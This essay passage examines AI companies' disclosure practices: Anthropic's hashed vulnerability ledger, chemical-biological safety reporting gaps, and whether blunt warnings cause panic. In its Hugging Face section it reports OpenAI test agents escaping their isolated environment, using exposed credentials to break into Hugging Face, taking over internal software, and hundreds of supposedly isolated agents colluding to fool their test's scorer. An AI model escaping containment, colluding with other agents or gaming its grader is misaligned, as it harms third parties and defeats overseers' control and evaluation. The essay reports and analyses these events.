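The dashboard gives no total for the findings whose details Anthropic has released, but it lists 95 public CVE records, which are entries in a standard catalogue of software flaws. These cover 91 findings, because four have two records each. Anthropic has therefore released details of at least 91 findings, or about 2% of those it has reported. The true number is probably somewhat higher, because some other findings have only an advisory on the code-hosting site GitHub, and maintainers can choose not to issue an advisory at all.

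After seven months, maintainers have patched only about 12% of the flaws reported to them, and most of the rest still have no known patch. A 90-day deadline works only if maintainers can fix a flaw in that time, and many of these projects have never had to deal with so many reports. Anthropic tries to agree on a manageable pace with each project before sending it large numbers of findings. In August, Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) announced a $35 million fund to help secure open-source software, the freely shared code on which much other software depends.

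Anthropic also seems to have been slow to follow its own schedule. About three weeks after the dashboard opened, VulnCheck counted 27 released findings and another 10 that had passed the 90-day deadline without release. It expected 168 more to reach the deadline within the next 30 days. The policy lets Anthropic adjust deadlines in extenuating circumstances, so a late release doesn't necessarily break it. But Anthropic promises to explain adjustments only "as appropriate", and without an explanation, an outsider can't tell a sensible extension from a missed deadline.

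Some defenders had to wait for information that others already had. Glasswing's members worked under confidentiality agreements, which an Anthropic spokeswoman said the members had first requested. Anthropic later loosened the agreements so that members could share what they learned. The Next Web's *Project Glasswing partners can now share Mythos findings beyond the programme* reports that financial regulators had privately pressed for this because the programme left most of them out.

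### What a cryptographic commitment proves

A hash function turns any document into a short string of characters. The same document always produces the same string, but changing a single comma produces a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to work backwards from the string to the document, or to write a second document that produces the same string.

To commit to a finding, Anthropic writes up the details, runs the document through the SHA-3-512 hash function and publishes only the resulting hash. When it later publishes the document, anyone can run the same function on it. If the two hashes match, Anthropic can't have written or changed the document after it posted the hash. The document has to contain something unpredictable, or an outsider could hash guesses ("there is a flaw in Firefox") until one matched. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* explains that each document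 includes the flaw's location, a technical description and steps for reproducing it, so guessing would be hopeless.

Anthropic's public ledger holds 7,349 of these hashes, and the company adds information to each entry in stages. Before it reports a flaw to the maintainers, it shows only the hash and a date. After the report, it adds the date of discovery and the severity ratings. It names the project and the type of flaw only when the disclosure period ends. This seems a sensible way to limit the attention hazard, since just naming a program with a critical, unpatched flaw would show attackers where to look.

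Anthropic takes the commitment date from its own records and warns that this date can be earlier than the day the company computed the hash or first listed it. An outsider can be sure that a finding existed by a certain day only if someone independent saved a copy of the ledger containing the hash on that day.

A matching hash doesn't show that a flaw is real or serious, because a mistaken report can be hashed too. The hashed document records the severity ratings, so the company can't exaggerate them later without anyone noticing, but the original ratings may have been wrong. Readers need other people's checks to judge whether a flaw is real and how serious it is. The outside firms confirmed 94.2% of the candidates they reviewed, and when they and Claude both rated a finding's severity, they agreed exactly 88% of the time. But Anthropic engaged these firms itself, and it sent 3,225 findings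 to maintainers without the firms' review. It notes that some of those may be false positives.

Commitments also can't show that a list is complete, because Anthropic decides which findings to commit to and nobody could tell from the ledger that it had left one out. Once it has posted a hash, hiding the finding is harder, because it promises never to remove a hash and to mark any finding it withdraws. But if it withdraws a finding before releasing it, outsiders see only the hash, the date and the word "withdrawn".

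Outsiders can learn little from a sealed entry, as the dashboard's November update shows. Anthropic announced that it had lowered three of its totals, including the number of findings reported to maintainers, mainly because it had discovered that many of them duplicated its other findings. Until then, an outsider looking at the hashes could not have told the duplicates from separate flaws.

### The reports on the Hugging Face attack

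Details of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face also came out in stages. OpenAI had been testing how well its models could find and exploit software flaws. Some of the agents escaped their isolated test environment through flaws in another company's software, found login credentials left exposed online, and broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems.

Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, before anyone knew who was responsible. On 21 July OpenAI said its models had done it. OpenAI (2026) promised a technical report in the coming weeks, and The Record quotes it saying it would share more about the vulnerabilities when its investigation was complete. Hugging Face published a 23-page account on 29 July, while OpenAI added seven bullet points to its earlier post, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI's full report followed on 26 August.

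In that report OpenAI describes the main flaws, names the software that contained them and traces how the agents moved from one system to the next. It had already reported the flaws privately to JFrog, the software's maker, and helped JFrog reproduce them and check the patches. This is broadly how coordinated disclosure should work, and it let OpenAI publish operational detail that would have been reckless to release in early July.

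OpenAI also disclosed facts that embarrassed it. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm about the agents' activity, and staff advised that the test did not need to stop. On 5 July they found that agents had taken over a piece of internal software. They shut it down, made repairs and resumed cyber testing two days later. The events that led to the attack began the next day. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) opened with these missed warnings. Hugging Face had already published its own account, so OpenAI could hardly have hidden its involvement, but outsiders would probably not have learned of the June alarm unless OpenAI had told them.

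Some omissions are harder to explain by the danger of helping attackers. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, points out that OpenAI's report left out the exact prompt it gave the agents. The report also included no code, though Hugging Face had published specific lines in July, and none of the agents' messages that OpenAI staff had shown at a security conference three weeks earlier. The prompt is evidential detail, because readers need to know the agents' instructions to judge how far the agents departed from them. OpenAI did not answer Forlini's question about it.

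Part of the answer came from a separate 91-page investigation, for which two researchers from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI's offices. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that each agent was instructed to use only one specified flaw and warned that it would fail if it used any other approach. The researchers found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack, mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it.

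OpenAI had the right to redact any non-public information from the report by Wijk and colleagues, except the general scope and terms of the work. It removed some figures on the length of the agents' records and some background on how it had trained and used the main model. Wijk and colleagues mark these redactions and give the reason as "IP" (intellectual property). OpenAI also limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to thirty, down from more than a hundred in the researchers' private version. The researchers paraphrased some of the rest and, in one place, left out search terms that would have named outside services not yet publicly linked to the attack.

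Withholding details to protect those services benefits other people, and that reason may no longer apply once the services come forward. Keeping trade secrets, by contrast, protects the company's own position. The company may have every right to keep them, but no patch will ever make them safe to share with a competitor. Wijk and colleagues state that, apart from the redactions they mark, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, which is useful evidence because they saw the fuller version.

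The researchers can vouch only for what they were allowed to investigate. OpenAI limited the investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July, which excluded the agents' earlier misbehaviour in training and their later break-in to more of OpenAI's own systems. The agreement also excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards and its planned repairs. The researchers couldn't run the model responsible for most of the attack because OpenAI had blocked access to it. They also acknowledge that some of their drafting decisions considered the risk of discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in again. As with the hashes, readers can be fairly confident in the material included but can learn little about anything else.

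### When no patch is coming

Temporary secrecy makes sense if somebody will write a patch and most users will install it. But some old machines run software that nobody maintains any more, and others can't easily be taken out of service for an update. Publishing a flaw in such a machine gives attackers a target that may last for years, while withholding it leaves the owners unaware that they should disconnect or replace the machine. In these cases it may be best to name the product and tell owners how to protect themselves without explaining the flaw. That creates an attention hazard, but it lets the people at risk act.

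It is harder still to decide when to release details of weaknesses in an AI model's own safeguards, because there may never be a day when everyone has installed a fix. If a tester finds a way of phrasing requests that gets past a model's refusals, the developer can block that phrasing without fixing the underlying weakness, and the same trick may work on its next model or a competitor's. Anthropic asks outside researchers not to reveal that a flaw exists in any of its systems until it gives written permission, but when it reports flaws to other software makers, it sets a 90-day disclosure deadline.

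Withholding a whole model has no fixed end date either. Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026) reported in April that Anthropic would not release Mythos Preview publicly until it had safeguards to control the model's most dangerous capabilities. By late August, Anthropic had put a successor, Claude Mythos 5, into its security product and was planning to give more defenders access. Outsiders can't check whether a company's safeguards are good enough as easily as they can check whether a maintainer has issued a patch. A developer may have good reason to keep a working bypass of its safeguards secret indefinitely, but it could still publish how many testers tried to defeat them, how long the testers had and how often they succeeded.

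## What company safety reports omit, and whether the hazard explains it

If companies leave things out of their safety reports for fear of helping attackers, most of what is missing should be dangerous to publish. Chemical and biological tests are a good place to check this, because the fear is most reasonable there and researchers have gone through several reports item by item to see what is missing.

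### The STREAM reporting standard

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, August 2025) lists 28 things that a safety report should disclose about its chemical and biological benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks used to score a model. The list has six parts, which cover the threat a test relates to, how testers built and graded it, how they got the model to do its best, how the model scored, how people or other systems scored, and what the company concluded. Nearly all of this is detail about the evidence, such as the number of questions or whether the model's safeguards were on.

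The drafters tried not to ask for anything hazardous. They consulted 23 outside experts, some of them from AI companies, and changed or dropped criteria that experts flagged as sensitive. Their examples of information hazards are detailed instructions for acquiring a chemical or biological weapon, how to carry out critical steps in an attack, and little-known facts about specific pathogens. All three are operational details, a much narrower category than Bostrom's definition covers.

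A company can also get credit for a sensitive item it withholds if it says that it gave the item to an independent party, such as a government AI safety institute, and that party makes a public statement about it. A company that withholds only dangerous details and gets an outsider to vouch for them should therefore score well.

STREAM gives a company credit only for information in the safety report itself, even if readers could find a missing figure in the benchmark's original paper. It does not assess whether a test was any good, so a company could get full marks for a clear account of a poor test.

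### Three reports from spring 2025

In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (October 2025), Reed, McCaslin and Righetti applied the standard to three reports from that spring: OpenAI's on o3, Anthropic's on Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's on Gemini 2.5 Pro. They chose these reports for being among the most detailed available. Some other companies had published no report on their main model, or too little to compare.

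For most of the tests, two analysts scored the report separately, then all three researchers met to settle disagreements, occasionally by majority vote. Only one analyst initially scored the Gemini report. The researchers sent their judgements to each company's safety team and considered any objections before finalising the scores. All three had helped to write STREAM, so they were judging the reports by their own idea of good reporting. The companies had published their reports before STREAM existed, so they couldn't have written them to meet it.

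Some of STREAM's 28 criteria are alternatives, such as those for tests graded by people and those for tests graded by a program. Counting each set of alternatives once leaves 23 criteria. Sixteen of these were at least partly met by one or more reports, including eight that were fully met. No report met the other seven, even partly.

The reports met a smaller share of the criteria for individual tests. OpenAI's report at least partly met 11 of the 20 applicable criteria for one test, but only 8 of 22 for another. Anthropic's met at most 11 of 23 for any test, and Google DeepMind's met at most 5 of 19.

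The reports often omitted different information, which weakens the security explanation. All three companies used versions of the same virology test. Google DeepMind gave margins of error for its result but no scores for human experts, while OpenAI and Anthropic gave the experts' scores but no margins of error. Since at least one company published each kind of number, it seems more likely that the companies had different reporting habits than that they thought the numbers were dangerous.

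### Would the missing details have helped an attacker?

Google DeepMind's report compared Gemini 2.5 Pro with earlier Gemini models on six chemical and biological tests. Readers could see that the new model was somewhat better, but not whether "better" meant a weak student or a specialist. Reed and colleagues added the scores of human experts. Gemini beat the experts on three tests and was plausibly within the margin of error on the other three. (On the virology test the experts had answered a harder version, so that comparison flatters the model.)

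Hazard doesn't explain why Google DeepMind's report omitted those expert scores. They came from papers that anyone could read, so repeating them would not have helped an attacker. But a legislator who read only the report could easily have missed that the model had reached expert level.

The o3 report has a subtler problem, which is that its test format did not show a difference between o3 and an older OpenAI model, o1. OpenAI had the models pick one correct answer per question on the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks how to fix problems in laboratory procedures, and both scored 59%. SecureBio, the biosecurity organisation behind the test, recommends requiring models to pick every correct answer and no wrong ones. In that format, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%.

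The format matters because an easy test can hide differences between good candidates. Someone guessing at a question with five options has a one-in-five chance of picking the single right one. If one or more options may be right, there are 31 possible answers, and the guesser's chance falls to about 3%. Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, note that in the harder format, expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities, half of o3's score.

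This doesn't look like evasion. OpenAI stated which format it had used, and SecureBio published its recommendation only after the o3 report came out. For a different test, OpenAI clearly explained how it had changed the format and why. But the virology result needed a similar note warning that equal scores in the easier format might not mean equal ability. The warning would hardly have helped an attacker, since anyone choosing between the two models would have tried the newer one anyway.

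Hazard better explains what Anthropic left out. Its report on Claude Opus 4 described a private test of 33 questions about biological weapons, including "specific steps of the weaponization pathway", but gave no sample question. Publishing the full set might well be dangerous, because it would show which steps the experts thought important. Without any sample, though, readers can't tell whether the model had to recall facts or plan a procedure, or whether a good answer was one line or several pages.

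Reed and colleagues suggest printing one question with the sensitive parts blacked out, as OpenAI did in a 2024 study. McCaslin and colleagues give an invented example that hides the pathogen, the property to be changed and every step of the answer, but readers can still see how long and technical the answer has to be. A company worried that even the outline of a question gives something away could describe the format in words instead, since "open-ended questions, each needing a plan of about a page" is of no use to someone building a weapon.

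Ho and Berg also found that one threshold in the same report may have been impossible to reach. In its trial of whether Claude helps people plan to acquire a biological weapon, Anthropic used a fivefold improvement over the internet-only group as one of its thresholds for significant additional risk. The internet-only group scored 25%, so a fivefold improvement would be 125%. Anthropic didn't say in the report whether scores could go above 100%. Disclosing the maximum score surely wouldn't help an attacker, even if disclosing the scoring guide might.

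Ho and Berg reviewed eight companies in June 2025 and thought that fear of spreading hazardous information was "unlikely to be the full story", since reports also left out harmless details that readers needed. They suspected that incentives contributed, because a company that finds a dangerous capability has to do extra safety work. This incentive is a reason for suspicion, but it doesn't show why a company left out any particular detail. Anthropic, whose report contains the 125% puzzle, also disclosed more than the other seven. It described ten biological tests for Claude Opus 4, while OpenAI described four for o3 and a smaller related model. As far as Ho and Berg knew, xAI, Mistral, Alibaba and DeepSeek had not said whether they ran any.

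Comparisons by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with AI risk, show the same spread. Its *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) records that Meta mentioned expert-designed tests but gave no details or numbers. Its *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) shows that Anthropic was the only one of seven companies to report an uplift trial with human participants, in groups of 8 to 10 people. Amodei's January essay left out group size, the kind of figure his company had already published for at least one trial. Group size matters because one unusually good plan can noticeably raise the average in a group of eight.

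Counting the gaps in companies' safety reports may be unfair to the company that discloses the most. Each test a report describes gives critics another chance to find something missing, a chance they don't get when a company publishes nothing.

### What has changed since spring 2025

Reed and colleagues scored three reports from a short period, and their impression was that reporting had become more detailed over time. Some evidence supports this. The November 2025 edition of the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* credits an Anthropic system card with describing how testers set up the model, how people scored, and which results would rule a danger in or out. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that a decision to raise the risk level in an Anthropic risk report was "genuinely contested inside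 the company". STREAM asks companies to disclose such disagreements, which can embarrass a company but don't help an attacker.

Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026) point out in *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* that Anthropic blacked out key sections of its risk report on Claude Mythos Preview, the model it withheld because of its hacking ability. They consider this telling because Anthropic's disclosure was otherwise the most cooperative they could find.

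*Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment of a later model, raises two more concerns. The reviewers suspected that Anthropic had not given the model enough computing time on one test to show its full ability, and asked the company to publish scores at several levels of computing time or justify the level it chose. They also found that Anthropic had let outsiders assess other risks, such as the model acting on its own, but had disclosed no such assessment for chemical and biological risks. If the details of those risks are too sensitive to publish, independent review of them becomes more important.

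A much larger dataset suggests that secrecy about danger isn't the main cause of incomplete reporting. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) collected published results from AI benchmarks, most of which have nothing to do with weapons, and checked whether each result included the basic settings needed to rerun the test. Of about 50,000 results, 96.5% lacked at least one of these settings. Both the developer and an outsider had published results for 180 pairings of a model and a benchmark. On average, the outsiders reported 16.6% of the settings and the developers reported 0.0%.

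The dataset draws on public databases and leaderboards, so it may miss settings that a developer gave only in a long report. Even so, developers seem to leave out the same kinds of detail whether a test is harmless or dangerous. Habit, haste and commercial caution could explain the omissions in both cases, but fear of helping attackers could explain them only when the test is dangerous.

### Reasons for leaving evidence out

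One good reason for companies to withhold parts of a test is contamination. If test questions are on the internet, developers may accidentally train future models on them, and a model that has memorised the answers will look more capable than it is. To guard against this, SecureBio hides traceable markers in its tests and keeps some answers from the companies whose models it examines. Contamination justifies keeping most of the questions private, but a company could publish one question out of 33 with very little harm to the test, and the experts' average score with none.

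Legal limits can be harder to avoid. Anthropic's *Nuclear safeguards for AI* describes the company's work with the US National Nuclear Security Administration on a program to detect harmful questions about nuclear technology. The agency had to keep some information classified, and Anthropic had to protect its users' data, so they tested the program on invented questions. A company can't publish information that a government restricts, and sometimes it never receives that information. It can still tell readers that the law is the reason for an omission.

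An attacker might learn little from knowing only the branch of biology a company tested, the stage at which the model helped most or the name of the model that did best, but could learn more from all three together. The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Its *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*, from March 2025, recommends sharing information more widely only when there is high confidence that it won't create an information or attention hazard.

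Yet this cautious document puts a good deal in its public category. The Forum says reports should describe who took part in a study, state its limitations and give the scores of human participants, which it thinks "likely would not exacerbate risks". It also asks for one sample question from each benchmark, with hazardous parts blacked out. These are general recommendations that allow exceptions, but they appeared before all three reports that Reed and colleagues examined. By the standards of the companies' own industry body, Google DeepMind could have published the human scores and Anthropic a redacted question.

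The Forum is more protective of elicitation, the work of getting a model to perform at its best through careful prompts, extra tools or further training. The security argument is strongest here, because a full account of how testers got the most out of a model on a weapons test might also help people misuse it. Companies also have a strong commercial reason for silence, since competitors would like to know the same techniques. None of the three reports gave full details. The Forum suggests that companies could publish the number of hours their staff spent on elicitation. This would reveal no techniques but would help readers judge whether a low score came from a weak model or too little effort in testing.

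The Forum suggests that researchers may choose to keep most of the potentially harmful information private if a model crosses a danger threshold. This could backfire. If a company published full details whenever a model did badly on a weapons test and said nothing whenever one did well, everyone, including attackers, would soon learn that silence meant danger. The company could avoid this by deciding before the test which facts it will publish regardless of the result, such as the number of participants and the comparison group's score.

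The Forum also reports that some experts think companies should disclose more when they claim that a model *lacks* a dangerous ability. This seems right, because outsiders need the details of the test to find any mistake in the claim, and those details are less likely to help anyone do harm if the claim is true.

Finally, a company may say that it has already shown the details to a government institute. Reed and colleagues acknowledge that several developers do this. It is a real safeguard, particularly for operational detail. But testing before release can happen under severe time pressure, and a wider readership may spot what a few busy officials miss. It took outside work to show that o3 was better than o1 at virology, and outside readers noticed the threshold of 125%. Vishwarupe and colleagues propose a stricter rule for papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI research conference. Under it, researchers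 who can't show their evidence even to a confidential panel could still mention the result, but they couldn't use it to claim that a model is below a danger threshold or that its safeguards are adequate.

### A study that published its evidence

A large laboratory trial shows how much researchers can safely disclose. SecureBio's *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy* describes uplift studies as the strongest possible evidence about AI and biological risk. The Frontier Model Forum recommends keeping the detailed methods of such studies private or within trusted networks. But the Forum also helped fund the trial reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), which describes its methods at length.

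Hong and colleagues recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience and gave them up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in summer 2025. They randomly assigned 77 people to use the internet and AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models ran without safety classifiers. Participants attempted five laboratory tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus, but the researchers used harmless materials and kept the tasks separate, so nobody made anything dangerous.

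The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks. Four people with AI did (5.2%), compared with five without it (6.6%). That difference could easily be due to chance, and two more successes would have put the AI group ahead.

Other results were more favourable to AI. In the AI group, 68.8% succeeded in growing cells, compared with 55.3% in the internet group, a difference that narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance. The AI group also got further through most of the smaller steps. When the researchers pooled all the tasks after the trial, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62.

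These numbers are more useful than a bare statement that AI "did not significantly help". Far fewer people succeeded than the researchers had expected, so the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting an effect if AI had doubled the odds of completing the core tasks. Hong and colleagues say this and also warn that their result isn't an estimate of the worst case. The models are now more than a year old, participants had only four hours of training in using them, and nobody had to find materials or set up a laboratory.

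The trial makes the tripling in Amodei's "doubling or tripling" estimate look unlikely for hands-on tasks with the models of that time, but it doesn't rule out a doubling. Amodei may have been describing a different sort of task, such as planning, and without knowing what his estimate measured, nobody can say whether it conflicts with the trial.

Hong and colleagues released their analysis code and their statistical plan, which they had registered before learning who was in which group. An advisory board of experts in biosecurity, virology and national security considered the risks of publication and approved it. The Forum, an industry body, had one representative on that board, so it had a say in publishing a result that was fairly reassuring for its members. But the registered plan left the researchers little room to adjust the main result.

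Another study from the same month suggests that researchers can publish a frightening result. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) gave novices biology problems to solve on a computer. Those with AI got over 17% right, against about 5% for those with only the internet. On one set of long virology questions, AI made no clear difference. The headline result might attract some attention from attackers, but it contains no method, and defenders can learn from it that AI helps novices far more with problems on a computer than it helped Hong's participants in a laboratory.

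### When competition and safety point the same way

Companies often have several reasons for keeping the same fact secret. In March 2023, OpenAI published a technical report on GPT-4, then its most capable model. The report gave the model's scores on many exams but left out its size, training data, training method and the computing power used to train it. OpenAI gave two reasons in one sentence, "the competitive landscape" and "the safety implications of large-scale models".

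Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, gave The Verge a more precise explanation that month. He said that GPT-4 had been hard to develop and that many companies wanted to do the same. Safety was not yet as important a reason for withholding details as competition, he said, but this would change as models grew more powerful and easier to misuse.

Leaders rarely rank their motives so plainly. Without his remark, readers of the report could easily have assumed that safety came first. The safety reason wasn't necessarily an excuse. If publishing the details of a powerful model would help careless rivals build one, secrecy might protect the public as well as OpenAI's profits. But someone planning an attack in 2023 could not have trained a rival to GPT-4 from a description of its size and hardware, so OpenAI's competitors had the most to gain from those details.

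When a company gives two reasons for a whole list of omissions, readers can't check either one. OpenAI could have said which items it withheld from competitors and which from attackers. The same goes for today's reports, where Reed and colleagues suggest that companies may withhold elicitation methods for both reasons.

### Rules that wait for evidence

The gaps in company reports also affect the law. In his January 2026 essay, Amodei argues for starting with laws that require companies to be open about their models and safety practices, and for adopting tougher, more specific rules if more specific evidence of danger appears. He hopes the openness laws will produce that evidence. He sensibly wants to avoid burdensome rules against dangers that may turn out not to exist.

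But the companies already have much of that evidence, including the models without safeguards, the private tests and the results. Bengio and colleagues describe a wider gap between what governments need to know and what anyone can show them. Vishwarupe and colleagues quote them as writing that reliable testing before release "has become harder to conduct", partly because models can now tell when they are being tested, and that outside assessments "remain limited and non-standardised". If stronger rules depend on specific evidence, a company that decides which specifics to publish has some control over whether those rules are adopted.

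Amodei knows that companies have a conflict of interest, and his openness laws are meant to reduce it. The outside testing he called for in June would also give companies less control over the evidence. Either measure could help, but a law that requires only "a summary of testing" might produce reports with the same gaps as those from spring 2025.

STREAM asks companies to state what test results would have led them to a different conclusion about a model's danger, and none of the three reports did so adequately. Anthropic published thresholds for individual tests, and OpenAI had set some internally, but neither explained what combination of results would have changed its overall judgement. A company could publish that explanation without revealing any laboratory method. Without it, a legislator who agrees to wait for stronger evidence can't know what would count, and a company can always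 reply that the evidence isn't strong enough yet.

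## Does frank talk about AI danger cause panic?

A company could publish every number in its safety reports while its chief executive described the danger so mildly that few people noticed it. The usual defence of this mildness is that blunt language would cause panic. "Panic" can mean any strong fear, but disaster researchers use it for flight or other self-protective action that disregards others and makes the harm worse. By that definition, someone who reads about AI, sleeps badly and writes to a senator is frightened but isn't panicking.

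### What AI leaders have said about panic

Few AI company leaders have said publicly that they soften their language to avoid panic. Amodei came close to the subject in a television interview on 13 September 2026, the day after he published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. According to Infobae's *Durante demasiado tiempo la industria le mintió a la gente* (2026), the interviewer asked him twice whether the situation was a five-alarm fire. He replied, "It doesn't mean we need to panic today" (quoted in English in Africanews' *AI creators step up calls for a slowdown*, 2026), and called the situation a warning sign that the industry needs to slow down.

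Amodei was telling viewers how worried to be, and he didn't say that he had toned anything down. The headline of CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026) comes from another of his remarks, "For too long the industry lied". He accused much of the industry of presenting AI as positively as possible and said that Anthropic had never done so, though he is not a neutral judge of his own company.

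Amodei was more guarded on CNN that weekend, when Anderson Cooper asked him for the probability of catastrophe. According to International Business Times' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Tells CNN's Anderson Cooper He Fears AI*, he replied that a fixed percentage makes the outcome sound like "a roll of the dice", when it depends on choices that companies and governments have yet to make. He seems to have been more worried about fatalism than about panic. In 2025, however, he had put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at 25%, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*.

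Altman has openly softened his tone. "I don't want to go too doomer here," he told Axios (2026) on 2 September, shortly before he addressed a summit of technology ministers in North Carolina. He added that "it has all gone quite well so far" and also said that "we are just sailing in unknown waters". He told the summit that OpenAI's people were "pragmatic centrists" who wanted to avoid both blind optimism and doomerism, and gave accuracy as the reason. In an earlier interview, in TIME's *The Leadership Brief*, he argued that people won't manage the danger unless they "talk very frankly about how badly it could go wrong".

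Other leaders have played down the danger or said companies can handle it. Suleyman, who had signed the extinction statement in May 2023, called talk of existential risk "a completely bonkers distraction" that September (Fortune, 2023). He thought privacy, bias and other practical problems deserved the attention. On the 80,000 Hours podcast, he also complained of the opposite of panic, a reluctance to think about dark possibilities that he called "pessimism aversion" and said he had met throughout his career.

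Zuckerberg argues that companies have both the responsibility and the incentive to make their systems safe, according to Outlook India's *‘Right To Be Afraid’*. In 2023 Nick Clegg, then a senior Meta executive, compared fears about AI to an old "moral panic" over video games (Hogg, 2023, *Meta exec and former U.K. Deputy Prime Minister compares AI fears*). Clegg meant that the fear was exaggerated, not that the danger was real but the public couldn't bear to hear about it. Hassabis, Nadella and Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, don't seem to have given panic as a reason for soft language in any well-known statement, though all three give many interviews and may have said so in one.

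Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, offered another explanation. In his resignation post, quoted in Spanish in El País' *El fundador de Anthropic afirma que "la industria mintió" sobre el peligro*, he wrote that many executives and senior researchers tone down what they tell the press to seem sensible, although he had heard the same people express fear. If he is right, they were protecting their reputations, but this is one former employee's account, and he had been at Anthropic for only four months, after working at OpenAI.

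Fear of panic is therefore mostly a motive that other people might attribute to AI leaders. It could still be a good reason for mild language, even if hardly anyone has claimed it, but only if blunt warnings would cause panic, the panic would do serious harm, and milder words would prevent it. Mild words would also have to do less harm, through lost preparation and lost trust, than the panic they prevented.

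### How people behave in disasters

The American sociologist Enrico Quarantelli, who later helped found the Disaster Research Center, began studying panic in the early 1950s and expected to find a lot of it. After decades of fieldwork, he and his colleagues concluded that mass panic is very rare, even when people are terrified. It tends to occur only when people think they may soon be trapped, feel powerless to do anything except run, and feel that nobody will help them.

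Frightened people usually stay with their families, friends and colleagues, look for information and do what seems sensible, rather than panic. Survivors of the 2001 attack on the World Trade Center mostly described people walking down the stairs in an orderly way and helping strangers who were hurt or tired. US investigators estimated that about 17,400 people were in the two towers, and that about 99% of those below the floors where the planes hit got out.

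Disaster research is an imperfect guide to AI warnings, however. Most of it concerns fires, floods and earthquakes, where people can see the danger and know roughly what to do. Researchers also find panic to be rare partly because they define it narrowly, excluding some harmful reactions that other people would call panic.

The accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 is a closer comparison, because nobody could see radiation and officials contradicted one another about it. Pennsylvania's governor advised pregnant women and young children within five miles of the plant to leave, which applied to about 3,500 people. Roughly 144,000 people within 15 miles left, about forty times as many. Most of them drove to stay with friends or relatives and came home within days. A warning can lead far more people to leave home than its author intended, and leaving can be a real hardship for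 them. But given the conflicting advice about an invisible danger to their children, leaving for a few days was reasonable and hurt hardly anyone else.

Officials who expect the public to panic can do more damage than the public does. They may hide information or treat ordinary people as a threat. Lee Clarke and Caron Chess call this "elite panic" in *Elites and Panic* (2008). After Hurricane Katrina in 2005, the mayor of New Orleans responded to reports of looting and violence by moving police from rescue work to stopping looters, while people were still stranded by the flood. Many of the worst reports proved false or exaggerated.

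### Why a bank run is different

The best evidence for keeping quiet comes from banks. Suppose a bank has 100 customers who have each deposited $1,000. It holds $20,000 in cash and has lent out the other $80,000. The loans are good, but they would fetch only $40,000 if the bank had to sell them today. The bank can pay everyone if they all wait, but if they all demand their money at once, it has only $60,000 and can pay just the first 60 people in the queue.

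A bank customer should stay if she thinks the others will, but if she thinks they will all run, staying leaves her with nothing, while running gives her a 60% chance of getting her money back. She would then be right to run, even though it makes things worse for everyone behind her. The economists Douglas Diamond and Philip Dybvig formalised this problem in 1983. A false rumour can ruin a sound bank this way, and so can a true statement that sounds alarming.

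On 8 March 2023, Silicon Valley Bank announced that it had lost $1.8 billion selling investments and needed to raise capital. The next day its chief executive asked clients to stay calm, and customers withdrew $42 billion. Regulators closed the bank the following morning. About 94% of its deposits were uninsured, so the people who owned most of the money were being sensible rather than hysterical when they tried to withdraw it quickly, and asking them to stay calm didn't change their incentives.

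Britain's Northern Rock had a similar run in September 2007, after news got out that it had asked the Bank of England for emergency help. Officials said the bank was solvent, but customers queued outside its branches for days, until the government guaranteed their deposits. The Bank of England's governor, Mervyn King, later told MPs that he would have preferred to lend to Northern Rock secretly. He had a point, because a few days of silence can prevent a run if someone uses them to put a rescue in place. Reassurance without a rescue is unlikely to work for long.

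News of a failing bank gives depositors a reason to withdraw their money before others do. A general warning about AI is different, because someone who decides that AI may kill everyone within ten years gains nothing by acting before her neighbours. She can worry, vote, protest or change career, but none of these leaves other people with less time or a smaller chance of escape.

Warnings about specific threats could start a run on a bank or on medical supplies. If a chief executive announced that criminals with AI were about to empty the accounts at a named bank, its customers would have good reason to move their money that afternoon. A warning about an imminent epidemic might lead people to buy masks that hospitals need. Here it makes sense to tell the bank or the health service first and give them a short time to prepare, much as people who find software flaws tell the maintainers before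 the public. This risk justifies briefly delaying a specific warning, but not years of mild language about AI in general.

Rival companies and governments may behave more like the bank's customers. Each might be safer if all of them slowed down, but each fears being the only one to do so. El País reports that soon after Amodei's essay appeared, Donald Trump and House Speaker Mike Johnson said AI development had to continue so that China would not take the lead. A warning that AI will be immensely powerful could therefore make rivals hurry. But rivals follow one another's models closely, so a chief executive is unlikely to slow them down by speaking calmly about AI in public.

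### BSE and the cost of reassurance

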